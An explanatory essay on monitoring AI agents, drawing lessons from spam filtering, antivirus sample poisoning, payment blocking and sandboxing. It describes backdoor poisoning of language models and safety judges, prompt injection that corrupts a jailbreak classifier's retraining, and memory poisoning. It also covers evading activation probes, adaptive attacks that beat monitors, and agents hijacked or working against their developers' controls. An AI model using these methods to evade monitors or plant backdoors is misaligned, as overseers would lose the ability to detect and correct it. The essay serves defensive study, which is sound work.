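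### The dispute over planted malware samples

Antivirus companies also learn from one another. They exchange suspicious files and verdicts, partly through VirusTotal, a service owned by Google. In 2010 Kaspersky publicised an experiment in which it had told VirusTotal that some harmless files were malicious. Reuters reported that within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten files dangerous. (In its own account, Kaspersky Lab (2015) gives the number of files as 20.)

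The same Reuters story, from August 2015, reported a far more serious allegation from two anonymous former employees. They said Kaspersky had secretly altered copies of important, legitimate files to look infected and submitted them to VirusTotal. Rivals' products would then flag the clean originals. The former employees said this had gone on for more than ten years, partly to punish companies that copied Kaspersky's work. Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had itself been a victim of such files in 2012.

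Somebody did plant files of this kind. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code on many customers' computers. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, traced the error to an altered copy of a legitimate file, and his team found thousands more. A former technology chief at the antivirus company AVG described waves of bad samples arriving about four times a year for four years. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and nobody has publicly identified who was responsible.

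Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he wasn't convinced by the allegation but agreed that companies copied each other. Dr.Web had sent a testing laboratory some clean, slightly modified files and said openly that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did.

When detectors copy one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. EMBER2024 labelled files using about 70 antivirus products, but if some of those products copy others, there are fewer independent verdicts than products. The same would be true of several AI monitors trained on one model's verdicts. Antivirus companies responded by checking shared samples more carefully, and security executives told Reuters in 2015 that false alarms of this kind had become much less of a problem.

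### Poisoned documents in a language model's training data

A monitor built on a language model has learned from text written by strangers before its developer collects any examples of attacks, because the model's pretraining data includes much of the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of that data to poison the model, which would be impractical for the largest models.

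In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents designed to create a "backdoor", which leaves a model behaving normally until it encounters a particular signal, in this case one that made it produce gibberish. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

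In fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor in this case made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. A developer who fine-tunes a monitor therefore can't count on a large supply of clean examples to dilute a few poisoned ones.

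The pretraining result concerns a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that companies give a model before release, and in one of their experiments, further pretraining on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

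*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) answers part of the open question. Its backdoors affected what an agent did and survived later training that was otherwise clean. But the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share of the 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's data. At the same share, the attack worked better on larger models.

According to the paper, monitoring an agent's actions is a more practical defence than trying to guarantee clean data. This should work if the monitor comes from a different source than the agent. If the developer builds both on the same pretrained model, they may share a backdoor, and the signal that triggers it in the agent could also reach the monitor.

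### Poisoned judges and safety classifiers

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of models that grade text. Poisoning 1% of the data for a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5 raised the average score of answers containing a hidden signal from 1.4 to about 4.6. When they poisoned 10% of a small safety filter's training data, the filter missed 83% of the toxic prompts that carried a signal, up from 45%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 93%.

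To raise the judge's score to 4.6, these attackers needed enough access to choose which training examples to corrupt and to change the labels. When they could alter only the text of randomly chosen examples, as someone posting on the web might, poisoning 10% of the data raised the average score from 1.3 to 2.3 with one kind of signal and didn't raise it with two others. Someone who can only send text to a monitor is closer to this weaker position.

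Tong and colleagues also found that averaging the parameters of two judges trained for related tasks defends against poisoning and takes little compute. In the most severe case, this cut the share of poisoned answers receiving the top score from 94% to zero, even though the attackers had poisoned both judges.

The most direct evidence about learning from attacks comes from *Rapid Poison*, in which Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied Rapid Response, a method for updating classifiers that detect jailbreaks. They say Anthropic uses the method in its safeguards. The developer collects jailbreaks that got past the classifier, has a language model write variations on them so that a few examples of a new attack can become many, and retrains the classifier on the results.

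Huang and colleagues built a version of this process with Google's Gemini models writing the variations and Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier. Their attacker could submit only jailbreaks, all of which the developer would label unsafe. But some of the jailbreaks also contained a prompt injection aimed at the Gemini models, which let the attacker influence the variations they wrote. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison about 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

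When the attacker targeted professional law, the retrained classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions on the subject. Across five targeted subjects, the average false-alarm rate was 78%, compared with 5% for subjects the attacker hadn't targeted. Other attacks made the classifier miss harmful requests. In one, it missed 87% of those that carried the attacker's chosen signal, while a classifier trained on clean data missed 6%.

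The misses are the more surprising result, because Graham-Cumming's attacker needed hundreds of thousands of messages labelled as spam to cause a few, while Huang's needed only a handful of examples labelled unsafe. An attacker can exploit the way language models generalise from their training examples, which a word-counting filter can't do. The injection also does more lasting damage than one that fools a monitor directly, because it has to fool only the model that writes the variations, and the error then affects every verdict of the retrained classifier.

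The developer can defend the process where hostile text enters it. A language model screening submissions caught about 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. Replacing Gemini with a model trained to resist prompt injection cut the false-alarm rate on legal questions from 98% to zero. Huang and colleagues warn that their attacks used fixed texts and that an adaptive attacker could do much better. Their tests also don't show how well the attacks would work on a company's own system, which may have other checks.

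### Where a monitor could learn from its own traffic

Huang and colleagues exploited the practice of fine-tuning on collected attacks. A developer can reduce the risk by training mainly on attacks that its own models generate, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and using real attacks to guide what those models generate. But something still has to read the real attacks, and if a language model does, an injection may influence what it passes on.

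A monitor can also learn without any retraining, by storing notes that it reads when making later decisions. *AGrail* (2025) describes a monitor for agents that updates its memory each time it checks an action. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, instead store rules based on mistakes that users report. Because a few reports can be misleading, their system uses a broad rule only when there is enough evidence for it. If later feedback has supported a rule *s* times and contradicted it *c* times, the system takes a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability from the low end of this distribution:

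Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

If the cut-off is the lowest 5%, for example, a rule with no contradictions has an estimated reliability of 0.22 with one supporting report and 0.87 with twenty. The system kept its advantage in tests where 20% of the reports were mislabeled, but those errors were noise, not the work of an attacker. Twenty reports count the same whether they come from twenty users or from one person with twenty accounts, so the formula needs something like Google's limit on how much any group can contribute.

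Stored notes can also let hostile text outlast the session in which a model reads it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests this in agents. The attacker alters one tool result, the agent's memory system saves something from it at the end of the session, and later sessions retrieve it with no further action by the attacker. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover these opportunities.

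The risk may be smaller in practice than the highest figures suggest. One earlier attack reportedly planted its text over 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the attack was tested largely under idealised conditions. These studies also concern agents, not monitors, though a monitor that saves notes from attacker-controlled content would be exposed in the same way. Its notes could be more dangerous than an agent's because they act as instructions for judging. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that an attacker could steer a judge's preferences by changing its written scoring criteria, without touching its training data.

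One safeguard is to have something other than the monitor approve each change. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, store what their system learns as small programs and have them independently audited. A program is easier to test than a change to a model's parameters, though if the auditor is a language model, it could be fooled too.

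Users' overrides of a monitor are another tempting source of labels, since each one seems to identify a false alarm. In OpenAI's Auto-review, an override doesn't extend to similar actions later. If the reviewer keeps receiving routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. The company also tracks overrides and frequently flagged commands, which can help its staff find mistakes without changing the monitor automatically.

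Treating every approval as proof that an action was safe would be a mistake even if nobody were attacking. A monitor trained on the testers' decisions in Anthropic's experiment would learn to allow most commands that are clearly dangerous.

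## Which defences against spam and malware held up

Spammers have been evading and poisoning filters for more than twenty years, yet most people's inboxes are still usable. Gmail has over 2.5 billion users and blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024). It blocked nearly 15 billion messages a day, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reported 100 million blocked phishing attempts a day.

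These are Google's own figures, and they can't include spam that nobody recognised. If they are right, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day still get through, or about one for every 170 users. Few people would stop using email because of that. Gmail achieves this partly by judging more than a message's words, which spammers can easily change.

### Who sent the message

Email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now let a provider check it:

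1. With SPF, the owner of a domain (such as a bank's web address) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
2. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the provider checks against a key published by the domain's owner.
3. With DMARC, the provider checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner can also say what should happen to mail that fails.

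Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and Kumaran reports that its users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. Since February 2024 it has required all three standards from bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's count of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This count doesn't measure the drop in spam, because some of the missing messages were probably legitimate and some spammers authenticate their mail, which they can do by buying a domain and setting up all three standards correctly.

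Authentication is useful mainly because it lets a provider judge senders by their record. Because providers check the "From" line, a spammer can't use a bank's good reputation just by typing its address, and has to break into an account with a good reputation or build a reputation by sending mail that people want. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells bulk senders to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.1%. Senders above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, so a sender can't avoid bulk-sender status by dividing its mail among them.

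Google also tells bulk senders exactly which requirement a rejected message failed. This does little harm here, though it seems to go against Bursztein's advice to give attackers as little feedback as possible. Knowing that a message failed SPF doesn't help a spammer who has no access to the bank's servers.

According to Bursztein, Gmail combines a reputation system with a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other undisclosed techniques. Adding innocent words to a spam message can fool the linear classifier, but it doesn't improve the sender's reputation. These detectors should therefore be less likely to fail together than an agent and a monitor that read the same text and belong to the same model family.

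In 2024 Google added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen says this model alone blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. The 20% is hard to reconcile with the claim that Gmail stops 99.9% of spam, unless the two figures measure different things. Still, Google evidently finds it worthwhile to have a language model read hostile text, as long as other detectors also examine the message.

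### What a million messages earn

A filter can also defeat spammers without stopping every message, if the messages that get through earn less than the whole batch costs to send. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured those earnings by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran some of the machines that relayed Storm's instructions and changed the links in spam it was already sending. The new links led to harmless copies of the advertised websites, where the researchers could count visitors without taking anyone's money.

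In 26 days, almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. That is about $7.80 in revenue per million messages, which the advertiser would have had to share with the pharmacy. Paying someone else to send the spam cost just under $80 per million. Kanich and colleagues calculated that this price would have to be 20 times lower for an advertiser to profit. They suspect that Storm's operators were sending the spam for their own profit rather than for paying clients, and that their margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt them. They warn against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

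Blocklists of computers known to send spam had already raised spammers' costs. Kanich and colleagues say these lists drove spammers to begin hijacking other people's computers. After a hijacked computer appeared on one such list, most email domains accepted a smaller share of its messages, although filters that had learned to recognise the campaign may also have contributed to the drop.

A miss rate low enough to make spam unprofitable may not deter an attacker who earns more from each success. At $80 per million messages and one success per 12.5 million, each success costs $1,000. A spammer who earns $50 on a sale of pills would lose money, but an attacker whose message led an AI agent to make a $5,000 payment would profit.

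### The banks that took the money

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced who registered and hosted the advertised sites, and made more than 100 purchases. Web hosting was plentiful, and domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk. But three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. Finding a new bank took days or weeks, and a seller who lost an account could also lose money the bank was holding back to cover complaints.

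Companies whose products were being counterfeited soon began to use this weakness. They bought the goods and complained to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and asked it to act. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked 40 sales operations over two years and checked what happened after a merchant account stopped working. If the account had drawn a complaint, the seller's next order went through a different bank 69% of the time and failed 21% of the time. Without a complaint, the figures were 46% and 18%.

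The campaign against counterfeit software was the most damaging, because it covered all the main sellers and pursued each new account they opened. "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for this software. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. Many online pharmacies survived too. Some demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, but this also put off real customers. One advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through.

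Sellers found it much easier to change what they told the banks than to get a working bank account. Card networks require each merchant account to carry a code for the type of goods it sells, which the seller supplies. In 2010 about 10% of the pharmacies' transactions had the wrong code. After Visa classified pharmacy codes as high-risk, the share soon rose to nearly 70%, despite heavy penalties.

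### What a program does

Malware writers can likewise change how a program looks more easily than what it has to do, and Saul and colleagues gave this as the reason their behavioural rules succeeded. Bursztein gives an example from Google's cloud service. When the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, criminals began using free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's computers. Google hadn't foreseen this, but its existing system for detecting unusual use of computing resources could pick out the mining because it sharply changed a machine's pattern of use. Criminals could disguise the mining program, but mining less to avoid notice would also have earned them less.

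Other kinds of harm are harder to notice. A program that copies one password uses hardly any computing power, and some malware does nothing harmful when it detects a test environment. Behavioural detection can also come too late if the first suspicious thing a program does is delete the user's files.

Code signing gives a scanner evidence about a program's origin. The publisher signs the program with a secret key, and the operating system can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. As with email, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. The attackers behind Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. But stealing a key takes far more work than adding innocent words to a file, and the issuer can revoke the key's certificate once somebody notices the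 theft.

### Protecting the scanner

A virus scanner can become a way into the computer. It usually runs with high privileges so that it can inspect everything, and it has to open files that attackers wrote, in many formats. Stevens (2018), in *Windows Defender's Sandbox*, explains that the large amount of code this requires is likely to contain bugs, and that an attacker who exploits one may gain the scanner's privileges. Scanning a malicious file could then be enough to let the attacker take over the machine.

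Researchers had found flaws of this kind in Windows Defender, although Microsoft said in 2018 that it had seen no real attacks using them. It fixed the flaws and then divided the scanner into two processes:

1. A privileged process handles the work that needs full access to the computer.
2. A second process, in a sandbox with few privileges, does the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted files and unpacking archives.
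3. The sandboxed process asks for the data it needs, and can't start new scans by itself.
4. If a file needs disinfecting, the privileged process does it. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over the sandboxed process could use disinfection to alter the file.

The sandbox has been available since 26 October 2018, according to Microsoft's documentation. An attacker who takes over the sandboxed process now needs to exploit another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The attacker might still be able to make the scanner report a malicious file as clean, so the sandbox doesn't make the scanner's verdict trustworthy.

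### Evidence that costs something to fake

Most of these defences either rely on evidence that is expensive for an attacker to fake or limit the harm when detection fails. Each has a rough equivalent for agents:

| Defence | What an attacker needs to get round it | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Control of a trusted domain or account | Provenance recorded by the surrounding software |
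| Reputation | A history of good behaviour | A record of which websites and payees have proved safe |
| Rate limits | Many accounts or internet addresses | A limit on repeated attempts after a block |
| Blocking payments | A new bank | A list of approved payees |
| Behavioural detection | A less conspicuous way to do harm | Judging commands by their effects |
| Code signing | A publisher's secret key | Installing software only from known publishers |
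| Sandboxing the scanner | A second flaw, to escape | Sandboxes for both the agent and the monitor |

Gmail's content classifiers don't fit this explanation very well. Spammers can easily change their wording, yet Google still uses classifiers that rely on it, presumably because users keep reporting new spam. Evidence that is easy to change can evidently remain useful if the defender receives enough fresh examples. Each defence's contribution to Gmail's results is also hard to determine, since Google doesn't publish figures for Gmail without its reputation system or authentication rules. The payment campaign comes closer to an experiment, because McCoy and colleagues could compare accounts that drew complaints with accounts that didn't.

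Provenance is harder for an agent to establish than for an email provider. The product review page with the hidden payment demand may come from a well-known shop's website, and the browser can confirm this, but a stranger wrote the review. If the software recorded only the website, it would give the stranger the shop's good reputation. It would have to label each review separately, as CaMeL labels each value, and most websites don't mark their text in a way that makes this easy.

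The payment bottleneck carries over to only some attacks. A thief who wants money from an agent needs an account to receive it, and ordinary software can check the account against a list. A thief who wants passwords needs only somewhere to send them, such as a website on a domain that costs less than $1, and an attacker who wants to destroy files doesn't need to receive anything.

### Narrow permissions

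Permissions can stop an attack even if no one recognises it. A website that lacks permission to send notifications can't send them, however it words them. Google says that permission controls, rate limits, abuse detection and machine learning on the phone have together cut unwanted Android notifications from Chrome by more than 7 billion a day (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Google Says Chrome Cut 7 Billion Unwanted Android Notifications Per Day*).

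OpenAI (2026) describes similar limits on the Codex agents that its own staff use. The sandbox limits file editing, and network rules let the agent reach expected websites, require approval for unfamiliar ones and block certain others. Its web searches return OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of live ones. Separate rules let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval and can block dangerous ones. Administrators set the most important requirements and users can't override them, so those limits still apply when users approve whole classes of commands to avoid interruptions.

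With these limits in place, less depends on OpenAI's automated reviewer. If hostile text persuades the reviewer to approve a connection to a forbidden website, the network rules should still block it. But they can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its work. For example, an agent allowed to publish code to a website can also publish a password there.

A monitor needs limits if it can open files or search the web while investigating. A developer could follow Microsoft's design by giving the monitor read-only access and letting separate software carry out its decisions. A hijacked monitor could then approve a bad payment but not make one itself. Tools that read the logs afterwards need the same care. OpenAI uses an AI agent to examine Codex's logs after a security alert, and those logs include tool results that an attacker may have written. Human staff then review the agent's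 analysis.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers have one source of evidence that spam filters never had. While a language model reads a text, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. A "probe" is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in those numbers. In its simplest form, it computes

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A high score might mean that the model is processing an attack. Since the model computes the activations anyway, a probe costs very little to run.

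In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, which is a serious weakness for monitoring agents. New designs handled long texts better, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well in other conditions. Combining probes with a language model that reads the text gave high accuracy with little computation, and Google has used the results to deploy probes in Gemini.

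A model's internal activations are harder to fake than words, because an attacker can't set them directly and usually can't see them. But the model still computes them from the text it reads, including the attacker's. An attacker who can test many texts may find one that hijacks the agent without raising the probe's score, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer found words that lowered a filter's score. If the model's parameters are public, the attacker can compute the activations on their own computer.

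Probes may help least against false claims. If a web page leads a model to treat a payment as approved by the user, the model's activations may look much the same as if the user had approved it. The difference is in the user's history, which the probe can't access. A probe might still detect something suspicious about the claim, but it can't check whether the claim is true.

### Where email is a poor guide

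The record of spam filtering makes agent monitoring look easier than it is, partly because a spam message that reaches the inbox does no harm until someone reads it and falls for it. Kanich and colleagues found that spammers made about one sale for every 12.5 million messages. When a monitor approves a harmful command, however, the command runs and may be impossible to undo. Developers can reduce this risk by making some actions reversible, for example by holding large payments for a day, but they can't take back a stolen password.

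Email providers also learn of their mistakes quickly because users report huge amounts of spam, though some of those reports are attempts to skew the filter. Confirmed cases of harmful agent actions are scarce, so constant retraining is less able to make up for an agent monitor's reliance on evidence that is easy to fake.

The word-counting spam filters of the 2000s couldn't follow instructions. If a message contained the sentence "deliver this email", the filter only added up the scores for its words. Taking control of a traditional scanner requires a programming error, which its developer can fix. A language-model monitor can be influenced by the text it reads without any programming error. Microsoft could put the code that opens hostile files in one process and the power to change those files in another, but the language model that reads the attacker's text also gives the verdict. A sandbox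 can't prevent a hijacked monitor from answering "allow", though it can prevent it from stealing files.

An agent monitor has one advantage over a spam filter because it can usually read what the user asked the agent to do. A spam filter rarely has information about what mail its user is expecting. If it had a record that the user was waiting for one invoice, from one supplier and for one amount, it could reject almost every fake invoice, however convincing it looked.

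## What tests can show about a monitor

Only testing can show how well a monitor uses what it knows about the user's wishes. The published test closest to everyday use included 52 real cases, and Claude Code's monitor missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few misses, chance could have put that figure well below or above the rate the monitor would show over a very large number of similar cases.

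### Nine misses in 52 cases

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share missed in the test, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For nine misses in 52 cases:

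1. *p* is 9/52, or 0.173, and *z*²/(2*n*) is 3.84/104, or 0.037. Together they make 0.210.
2. The square root is √(0.00275 + 0.00036), or 0.0557. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.109.
3. The divisor is 1 + 3.84/52, or 1.074.
4. The lower end is (0.210 − 0.109)/1.074, or about 9%. The upper end is (0.210 + 0.109)/1.074, or about 30%.

The result on synthetic data thefts is much more precise. The monitor missed 57 of 1,000, which gives an interval of 4.4% to 7.3% for the miss rate. Anthropic would need about 600 real cases to estimate the miss rate on them to within about three percentage points either way. It has few because an agent must attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody must notice and label it.

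The interval allows only for luck. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may be worse at catching those. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the monitor's quick first stage and to compare alternative designs, and a detector usually does better on cases its developer has tuned it on than on new ones. (The quick stage's miss rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 cases out of 52. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.)

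Trębacz and colleagues don't give sample sizes for OpenAI's safety tests, so nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval. In one test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions, which could mean 28 out of 31 or 903 out of 1,000. With 31 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%, and with 1,000, from 8% to 12%.

### What synthetic cases give away

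Developers have little choice but to use synthetic cases because, as AISI points out, a monitor that hasn't been used yet has no real attacks on record. But a narrow interval from 1,000 synthetic cases describes only the monitor's performance on similar cases, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect its verdict.

Testers often simulate a hijacked agent by giving an agent an ordinary task together with a harmful "side task". The monitor then receives a record of the agent's work that shows only the ordinary task as an instruction. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's reasoning sometimes still mentions a side task, and that such clues affect monitors' judgments. A monitor that becomes suspicious because of this mention will look better in the test than in real use, since an agent hijacked by a web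 page has no reason to write about side tasks.

A synthetic case can also be too hard to catch. If the company names and passwords are obviously invented, a monitor might let the action through because nothing real appears to be at risk. Or the harm may be too slight to deserve blocking. OpenAI gave this explanation for most of the additional prompt injections that its reviewer missed. In both situations, the test counts a miss that might not have occurred, or mattered, in real use.

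The harmless cases can also make a test misleading. If they come from employees' real sessions while a language model wrote all the harmful ones, a trained detector could score well by recognising machine-written sessions. *TESSERACT* has a rule against the equivalent mistake in malware testing, where a detector learns to tell new apps from old.

### Attackers choose their cases

Suppose a test set contains 20 kinds of attack, with 50 cases of each, and a monitor catches every case of 19 kinds but none of the last. Its miss rate is 5%, but an attacker who discovers which kind it misses will succeed every time. The 5% would accurately predict the miss rate in use only if real attacks came in the same proportions as in the test, but an adaptive attacker stops using the kinds that fail.

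In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the source of the results for PIGuard and Model Armor, Nasr and colleagues found that published defences failed once the testers adapted their attacks. In AISI's November 2026 study, Griffin and colleagues found that a monitor OpenAI had formerly used missed from under 1% to 23% of attacks, depending on how the testers made them.

Much of that range came from how much effort the testers put in. With a single method of generating attacks, the monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of them, depending on how far the testers had optimised the method. A developer who stopped optimising early could truthfully have reported that the monitor caught more than 99% of attacks.

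The miss rate could be even higher than 23%. Griffin and colleagues developed their attacks against stand-in monitors and only then tried them on the real one, so an attacker who could practise on the real one might do better. The figure also doesn't predict how often the monitor would miss real attacks. Griffin and colleagues say a developer would need to justify any claim that the true rate is lower because real attackers will be less skilled than the testers. They consider it an open problem to do so convincingly.

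### What a test report should state

A miss rate means little unless readers know how hard somebody tried to raise it. The two companies' launch reports on their monitors differ in how much they disclose:

| What readers need | Anthropic on auto mode | OpenAI on Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful cases | 52 real, 1,000 synthetic | Not given |
| Who attacked | Nobody adapted attacks to the monitor in the published tests | Human and automated testers, in addition to the fixed tests |
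| What the attackers knew | Does not apply | Not given |
| Budget and number of tries | Does not apply | Not given |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | About 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Dates of the test cases | Not given | March 2026 for the approved requests, not given for the harmful cases |

Readers can't tell how long OpenAI's testers needed to mislead its reviewer or how often their attempts succeeded.

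A developer should state whether the attackers had read the monitor's instructions, whether they saw its verdicts, and which parts of its input they could change. The developer should also state the limits on the attackers' working time, computing power, and number of attempts against each target, because repeated tries can turn a low miss rate into a high chance of success. Ideally, the developer would report the miss rate at several settings of these limits. Lowd and Meek did something close to this for spam filters in 2005, when they reported how many test messages a spammer needed to find each list of words.

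The false-alarm rate has to come from the same version and setting of the monitor as the miss rate, since a developer can improve either by making the other worse. The false-alarm rate also depends on who decided which actions were harmless. OpenAI relied on approvals from users, who approve nearly everything, so some of the 0.9% may have been requests that the reviewer was right to deny.

A language model may have been trained on a published collection of attacks, so a high score on that collection could partly reflect memorization. If a report gives the end date of the monitor's training data and the date of each test case, readers can look separately at the results on newer attacks. The report should also name the version tested, since the developer may later replace it.

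### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test a monitor that comes with a released product, as Yang and colleagues did with Claude Code and Codex. But the public can't examine a company's record of real incidents or the monitors that watch the company's own agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also notes that outsiders who test only a finished model don't learn whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments.

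*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company on behalf of an outside organisation, test specific claims about the company's internal monitors. Three of the six claims are that monitors operate in every internal setting where agents work, that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment" (roughly, an AI system running inside the company but outside its control), and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which carries out embedded evaluations, so he has an interest in companies adopting the idea.

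A monitor's miss rate covers only what the monitor reads, so it helps to separate coverage from capability. In summer 2026, two outsiders spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. One came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff.

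*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that about 99.2% of traffic from internal use of Codex was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its general API, METR estimated only 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. METR also found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

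People can miss things too. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how monitors at AI companies review agents' records afterwards and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose monitors read 94% of the traffic and flag 95% of the harmful activity in it, and the reviewers recognise 90% of what the monitors correctly flag. The company then catches 80% of harmful activity. If the monitors read only 75% of the traffic, it catches 64%. A test of the monitor alone would report 95% in both cases. (This assumes that harmful activity is spread evenly. An agent that could choose an unmonitored route would do better.)

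Testing can also support a company's claims. Earlier in 2026, Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. According to METR (2026), he found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

These exercises mostly concern agents that might work against their own developer. The proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn also excludes sandboxes and action blocking, because it is about whether a company would notice and disclose an incident. An evaluator who confirmed that a monitor detects rogue agents would still need a separate test with attacker-controlled content to learn how it responds to a web page containing a false claim that the user approved a payment.

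### Access and its limits

Embedded evaluation is expanding quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, partly to find out whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developer's controls.

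OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the four participants, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce isn't paid for the pilot and will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

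That last right is valuable because redactions can remove most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the speed of AI research rather than monitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. If a company redacted a monitor's miss rate in the same way, the public would have only the evaluator's opinion of it.

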